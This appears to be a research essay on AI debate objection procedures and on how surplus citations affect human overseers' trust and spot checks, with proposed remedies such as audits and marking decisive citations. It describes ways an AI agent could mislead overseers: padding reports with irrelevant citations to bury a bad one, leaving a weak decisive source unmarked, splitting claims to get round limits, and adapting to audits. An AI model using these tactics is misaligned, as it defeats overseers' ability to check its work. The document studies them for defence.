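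A debater with a weak case might object to every good source to distract the judge or use up the other side's words. Replies to objections should therefore not count toward the word limit for speeches. In training, a developer could also reduce a debater's reward for each failed objection. If a successful objection gains three points and a failed one loses one, a debater gains on average by objecting only when the chance of success is above 25%. A much larger penalty would teach debaters to leave doubtful citations unchallenged.

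The judge's errors are harder to deal with. Suppose a debater cites eight good sources and two bad ones, the opponent objects to all ten, and the judge rules correctly 80% of the time. On average, the judge removes 1.6 bad sources and 1.6 good ones. The share of good sources rises from 80% to 94%, but the debater loses a fifth of its good evidence. If the opponent objects only to the two bad sources, the judge still removes 1.6 of them on average, but no good ones. Limiting objections therefore helps keep good evidence in the debate, as well as saving time.

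A judge may also be unable to tell who is right, particularly about statistics or a specialist's qualifications. It should then be able to rule "cannot decide", which leaves the source in the debate with the objection and reply beside it. If the outcome of the debate depends on that citation, it should go to someone who knows the field. If no such person is available, several people could rule separately and take a vote. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the majority vote of small groups was right 62.5% of the time after a debate, up from 43.1% before it. Discussion among human judges did not improve accuracy further.

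Debaters also can't bring in missing evidence just by objecting to each other's citations. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong in Michael and colleagues' study, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. A debater that spends its effort attacking the other side's sources may make this mistake more often.

### What researchers have tested so far

No published experiment seems to have tested this whole procedure, though several systems contain parts of it. In *Tool-MAD* (2026), two debaters look up their own evidence, and if they can't agree, a judge receives scores for the consistency and relevance of each debater's arguments. The scores inform the judge's decision but don't exclude anything. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) describes an adjudicator that rules on every challenge and the reply to it. It scores the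 challenge and the reply for logic and ethics, but doesn't check whether a source supports a claim.

Pavlíček and colleagues published the closest test in November 2026. In their system, which they call a Tribunal, one model proposes quotations that support or refute a claim, and another looks for counter-evidence and missing qualifications. A program checks the quotations. An auditor then decides what each quotation establishes, without being told which model offered it or which side it was meant to help. A quotation counts only if the auditor's reading agrees with the proposer's, and a fixed rule turns the accepted quotations into a verdict. If no quotations are accepted, the Tribunal abstains.

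The researchers used 300 real claims, each with evidence that professional fact-checkers had found and some unrelated passages. Their small judge had nine billion parameters:

| Method | Claims judged correctly, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| Small judge, asked once | 186 |
| Small judge, majority of five votes | 196 |
| Tribunal alone | 153 to 164 |
| Small judge, replaced by the Tribunal whenever it reached a verdict | 195 |

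The Tribunal did worse on its own because it abstained on almost half of the claims, but its verdicts were right 77% to 81% of the time. Using it to correct the small judge worked about as well as asking that judge five times, at a similar cost. The result depended mostly on which model served as auditor and hardly at all on which models proposed the quotations, so developers who try the objection procedure should put their effort into the auditor, which makes the rulings. In this test, however, neither a larger auditor nor one from a different model family was more reliable.

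Unlike in the objection procedure, nobody in the Tribunal names a ground or answers an objection, and the evidence consists of short prepared answers instead of research papers. A direct test would use questions with known answers and published sources, some of them misleading. Researchers could run each debate without objections, with objections and replies but no rulings, and with rulings. The second version is necessary because Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that a single good critique may bring most of the benefit. Researchers should record the judge's accuracy, how many good sources the rulings remove, and how long each debate takes.

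## How surplus citations mislead human overseers

Most people who read an AI report have no opposing debater to attack its weak citations, so they have to decide for themselves which footnotes to open, if any. Citation padding, or adding citations without adding support, makes that decision harder. An added source may be irrelevant, copy a source the writer already cites, or support a statement that nobody doubted.

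Surplus citations can mislead overseers even when nobody intends them to. Some padding comes from habit. In a survey reported in *GhostCite*, 39 of 94 authors said that they copy reference entries without checking them, and 13 of 75 said that they cite papers suggested by an AI system without reading them. Other padding may come from a product's settings. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked nine AI systems the same 30 questions five times each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave exactly ten references every time, probably because of a fixed rule, while DeepSeek-V3 averaged 2.1. If a question has only two good sources, a system that always gives ten will pad. Training can also cause padding if the people or models that rate answers prefer more citations. A debater, or an agent that needs approval for its reports, could also pad as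 a strategy.

An overseer can't tell from the finished text which of these causes led to the padding, but the effects are the same. Padding can lead the overseer to trust a report more than its evidence warrants, and it makes the report take longer to check.

### Do people prefer answers with more citations?

For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes on a public website where visitors asked a question, read answers from two anonymous AI systems and chose the better one. They then estimated a coefficient for each feature of an answer, measuring how strongly that feature was associated with winning. A coefficient of zero means no association, and a coefficient of 0.29 means that an answer with one unit more of the feature, on a normalized scale, beats an otherwise equal rival about 57% of the time.

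The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209. For about 800 conversations, a language model also read the cited pages and labeled each citation as supporting, irrelevant to or contradicting its claim. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so voters favored both almost equally. Contradicting citations made no significant difference. Many of the irrelevant citations led to a page that covered a neighboring subject or stated something slightly different from the claim, so a voter would have had to read the page to notice the mismatch.

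These are correlations, and answers with many citations may have been better in other ways. Systems could also win without padding their citations. The most successful ones were models that reason at length before answering, and they cited fewer sources than comparable models that don't.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison for scientific questions in *SciArena* and got a different result. They collected more than 20,000 votes, initially from 102 researchers who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour of training. The coefficient for the number of citations was only 0.039. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.155 and irrelevant or contradicting ones had −0.154, so the second group hurt an answer about as much as the first helped it. However, because the study counted irrelevant and contradicting citations together, the penalty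 might come partly from the contradictions.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalyzed 12,249 of these votes and separated the number of citations from their diversity. They measured diversity with a formula from information theory:

> diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. An answer scores 0 if it cites one paper eight times and 3 if it cites eight papers once each. An increase of one standard deviation in diversity was associated with a 1.8-point higher chance of winning, and the same increase in the number of citations with a 3.5-point lower chance. In ResearchQA, a second set with only 169 comparisons by annotators with PhD-level training, the chance of winning was 11.7 points higher with more diversity and 6.5 points lower with more citations.

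This result may not conflict with Zhao and colleagues' small positive coefficient for the number of citations, because Hou and colleagues held diversity, length and content constant. If two answers are equally diverse, the one with more citations mostly cites the same papers again. The researchers may therefore dislike repetition rather than surplus sources. Ten irrelevant papers cited once each would raise both the diversity score and the count, and Hou and colleagues did not measure whether citations supported their claims.

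Four language models also judged the same pairs of answers. All four favored diverse citations in the SciArena data by 5.2 to 7.5 points, more than the researchers did. The models disagreed about the number of citations. Skywork, a model trained to predict preferences, penalized extra citations by 12.8 points, while two of the others showed no significant preference.

Unlike the human annotators, these models could not open the sources, so they had to judge references by their appearance. When Hou and colleagues scrambled the words in the titles or changed the publication years, the models' preference for the altered answer fell by 5.9 to 20.1 points. When they attached the links to the wrong titles, it fell by only 2.0 to 4.0 points. Yet a wrong link is usually worse than a wrong year for an overseer who wants to open the source.

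### What happens to trust

Two randomized experiments varied the citations but not the answers. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some people saw citations to web pages found by searching for the answer, and others saw citations to pages from earlier participants' questions.

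Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant. After adjustment for age, education and other characteristics, valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and replacing them with random ones lowered it by 0.27. Random citations therefore left trust only about 0.13 points higher than no citations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The analysis treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

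In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested 4,927 American adults on nine questions about topics such as gun control and vaccines. Adding references to an AI answer raised trust by 0.091 points on a seven-point scale. For seven of the questions, the researchers sometimes replaced one reference with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust fell by 0.021 points, which was not statistically significant. People given references spent about six seconds longer on each question, but the researchers found no sign that they noticed the bad ones.

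Li and Aral conclude that references create trust even when they are invalid. But each altered answer in the experiment kept its other references, so the experiment shows only that one bad reference among several good ones doesn't noticeably lower trust. An overseer faces this situation when a mostly sound report has one faulty citation.

The effects on trust are small in both experiments. In *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 5,151 people, the small effects of labels about sources and confidence on first impressions disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. That is reassuring when people soon see the result, as when they ask when to plant tomatoes, but an overseer who approves a report on drug safety may not learn of a mistake for years.

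### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Who judged | More citations | Bad citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miroyan and colleagues | Visitors to a public website | Preferred | Irrelevant ones preferred almost as much as supporting ones |
| Zhao and colleagues | Researchers | Made little difference | Penalized |
| Hou and colleagues | Researchers and PhD-level annotators | Fewer preferred at the same diversity | Relevance not measured |
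| Ding and colleagues | Online participants | One better than none, five no better than one | Random ones lowered trust |
| Li and Aral | US adults | Some better than none | One bad reference made no measurable difference |

Expertise is the most obvious explanation. A cardiologist can often tell from a paper's title that it is irrelevant to the claim, while someone outside the field would have to read it. This fits Li and Aral's finding that references raised trust more among people without a college degree. The type of bad citation matters too. Anyone can see that a random web address doesn't belong with a question about the moon, but it takes more knowledge to notice that a study tested the right drug in the wrong patients.

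Access to the sources also matters, but it only helps people who use it. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people could see a citation's address by moving the mouse over it, but did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). Random citations lost their advantage when people looked at them. Trust in those answers averaged 7.55, which was not significantly different from trust in answers without citations. But people went on to trust the chatbot's later answers as much as before, which suggests that finding one bad citation doesn't make them wary of the next.

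Other evidence confirms that people seldom check citations. In Ouyang and Narechania's study, twelve students judged the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. They clicked on only about 12% of the references even for the system whose references they used most, and their satisfaction remained high. Even among the 30 peer reviewers in *GhostCite*'s survey, 23 did not thoroughly check references, and 24 had never suspected a fake one.

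None of these studies randomly varied expertise, access and checking together, so this explanation is only plausible. Researchers could test it by showing the same answers to specialists and laypeople and requiring half of each group to open the sources.

### What padding does to a spot check

Suppose a report advises doctors that long-term opioid treatment is safe. It has eight citations, but the advice depends on one, Porter and Jick's letter, which doesn't support it. The other seven are sound. An overseer who has 15 minutes and spends three on each citation can check five. If the overseer picks them at random, the chance of checking the letter is 5/8, or 62.5%.

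Now suppose the agent adds 32 accurate citations for things nobody disputes, such as the year OxyContin came on the market. The advice still depends on the letter, but the chance that five random checks will include it falls to 5/40, or 12.5%. To get back to 62.5%, the overseer would have to check 25 citations, which would take an hour and a quarter.

Finding no fault is also less informative in the longer report. Suppose the overseer starts with a 30% suspicion that the decisive citation is bad, then checks five citations and finds nothing wrong. The table shows how much suspicion should remain, assuming that the other citations are sound and that the overseer would recognize a bad one:

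| | 8 citations | 40 citations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that five random checks include the decisive citation | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| Remaining chance that the decisive citation is bad, if the five are sound | about 14% | about 27% |
| Time to check every citation | 24 minutes | 2 hours |
| Citation precision, with only the decisive citation bad | 87.5% | 97.5% |

The last row is the most worrying. The padded report scores ten points higher on citation precision, although its advice is just as unsupported and the overseer is much less likely to notice this. Every added citation supports its own sentence, so an automated support check won't flag any of them.

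More citations may prompt more checking, but probably not enough. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, 59 of the 101 people who saw five citations per answer looked at one or more citations during the session, compared with 24 of the 96 who saw one per answer. The share who looked was a little over twice as high, with five times as many citations.

### Showing the passage beside the claim

A reader who sees the relevant words next to the claim doesn't have to open and search a document. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, measured how much this helps. They gave 162 people facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals, and about 30% of the facts were wrong. One group could consult the whole article. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and the last saw a second model's explanation:

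| What people could consult | Time per judgment | Judged correctly | Accepted as true | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three matching paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% |
| Another model's explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 41% |

The last column is calculated from the others. The paragraphs saved more than a quarter of the time without making people more gullible. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the three groups, but this hides the main danger of the explanations, which is that people who read them accepted more than half of the wrong answers along with nearly all the right ones. Saving 20 seconds does not make up for this when an overseer's job is to catch errors.

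Passages work less well for some claims. When the answer was a list or a summary, people given the full article did best, although their lead over people given paragraphs was not statistically significant. Readers need more than three paragraphs to check a conclusion that draws on a whole paper.

The experiment also used a simple search program to choose the paragraphs. A research agent that chooses its own could quote the most favorable sentence and leave out the next one, or attach so many quotations that nobody reads them. The report should give the page and paragraph of each quotation and let the reader expand the surrounding text in place. Warren and colleagues summarize earlier studies in which people often ignored links to outside pages but made more use of evidence that opened within the page. The added text takes up little space if it stays folded until the reader opens it. However,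 the agent has to save the source text, and publishers may not allow it to reproduce much of a paper.

### Marking and limiting citations

If the report marks its decisive citation, an overseer can find the cited letter in three minutes, whether the report has eight citations or 40. No other remedy saves as much time. The evidence for marking is still only arithmetic, since none of the experiments described here tested it on readers.

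The agent may misjudge which citations its conclusion depends on, or have a reason to hide a weak one. For example, it could mark a good study of short-term treatment and leave the letter unmarked. To guard against this, a second model can read the report without the marks and make its own list, checking for each citation whether the conclusion would still hold if the source were worthless. The overseer then reads every citation on either list. An agent could also mark nearly everything, so the report should rank its decisive citations and explain in one sentence what each contributes.

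A limit on citations is easier to enforce. Courts can similarly limit repetitive evidence under Rule 403. A limit for the whole report would be crude, because a survey of 40 drugs needs more sources than an answer about one. Such a limit would also give the agent an excuse to drop contrary studies first. A better rule allows one or two sources per claim, and more if the agent states what each extra one adds. Contrary evidence shouldn't count toward the limit.

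Even with a limit on citations per claim, an agent could split one claim into five trivial ones to make room for more citations, or cite one review in place of 20 papers. Splitting claims is harder to stop because each new claim would have a source that properly supports it. The limit therefore needs a rule against claims that don't help answer the report's question. Ding and colleagues' results suggest that shorter reference lists needn't reduce trust much, since people trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one, though the answers tested were at most three sentences long.

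### Random audits with penalties

Random checks will probably miss a single decisive error among 40 citations, but they are good at exposing widespread padding. If 32 of the 40 citations are irrelevant, five random checks have less than a one in 10,000 chance of missing them all. An overseer with 15 minutes could spend three minutes on the decisive citation and the rest on four others chosen at random, which would still almost certainly reveal the padding.

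An audit discourages padding if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. If each irrelevant citation is worth one point to an agent because it makes approval more likely, and an auditor checks one citation in eight, the agent must lose more than eight points for each one found. If the auditor recognizes only 80% of the irrelevant citations checked, the penalty must exceed ten points. In training, the penalty could be a lower reward. For a finished product, the overseer could send the whole report back.

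However, a fixed number of checks limits how much an agent can lose by padding heavily. Five checks can lead to at most five penalties, whether the report has 40 citations or 400. The auditor should check a fixed share of the citations or raise the penalty as the list grows. Because large penalties may lead an agent to leave out useful sources whose support is debatable, the auditor should keep the heaviest ones for clear cases, such as a source that contains nothing on the claim.

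An AI system could adapt to citation audits by padding its reports with accurate citations. The 32 citations about undisputed facts in the earlier example would pass an audit that checks only whether each source supports its sentence. The auditor also has to judge whether the sentence matters to the conclusion, and people will disagree about that more often than about whether the source supports it.

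### A second model that looks for contrary evidence

Surplus citations can fill a page with support and give the reader no sign that contrary studies exist. A second model can search for those studies without taking much human time, provided that it looks beyond the sources the report already cites. Singha Roy and colleagues' skeptic agent did not look beyond them.

The result has to reach the overseer in a form they can check. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. They had actually instructed that model to justify the answer, and participants trusted the answers more because of it. A model that argues against the report could cause the opposite mistake. In Elasky and colleagues' debates, some judges treated a critic's disagreement as evidence in itself. The overseer should therefore see the contrary passage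 before the second model's verdict.

The second model may also pad its answer with 20 weak objections if it earns credit for each one, which would leave the overseer with two long lists to check. Asking for only the strongest contrary study, or a statement that the search found none, keeps the extra reading to a few minutes. A short record of the search terms lets the overseer see whether the model searched seriously. For important reports, using a second model from another developer is worth the extra cost because it is less likely to miss the same studies as the first.

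### Raters who have to open the sources

A developer who rewarded a model for winning votes like those in Search Arena would teach it that an irrelevant citation is almost as good as a supporting one. Hou and colleagues point out that instructions to raters often leave the criteria unspecified, and that even experts take shortcuts when judging citations. They recommend setting clear rules on citations, giving raters tools that show the key passages, and giving model judges access to the sources.

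Peer review has a similar gap. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) reports interviews with reviewers, one of whom had "no impression" of any specific guidelines for checking citations. Several had become more suspicious of citations as AI-generated references spread, but hesitated to rely on AI to check them.

Requiring raters to open every source would take a lot of time. If each answer has six citations and each check takes three minutes, comparing two answers takes 36 minutes. For 12,000 votes, that is 7,200 hours. Having raters open only the most important citation in each answer would cut this to 1,200 hours. A developer could also ask for full checks on a small random sample and use the results to estimate how much the quicker votes favor bad citations.

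Raters who are told to open a source may still not read it. Like model judges, they should have to copy out the words that decide whether the source supports the claim, or write that there aren't any. Models trained on these ratings might learn to cite very long or paywalled documents, because tired raters are tempted to assume that the support is there somewhere. To remove that advantage, the instructions should tell raters to give no credit for a citation they can't confirm, unless the answer includes the passage.
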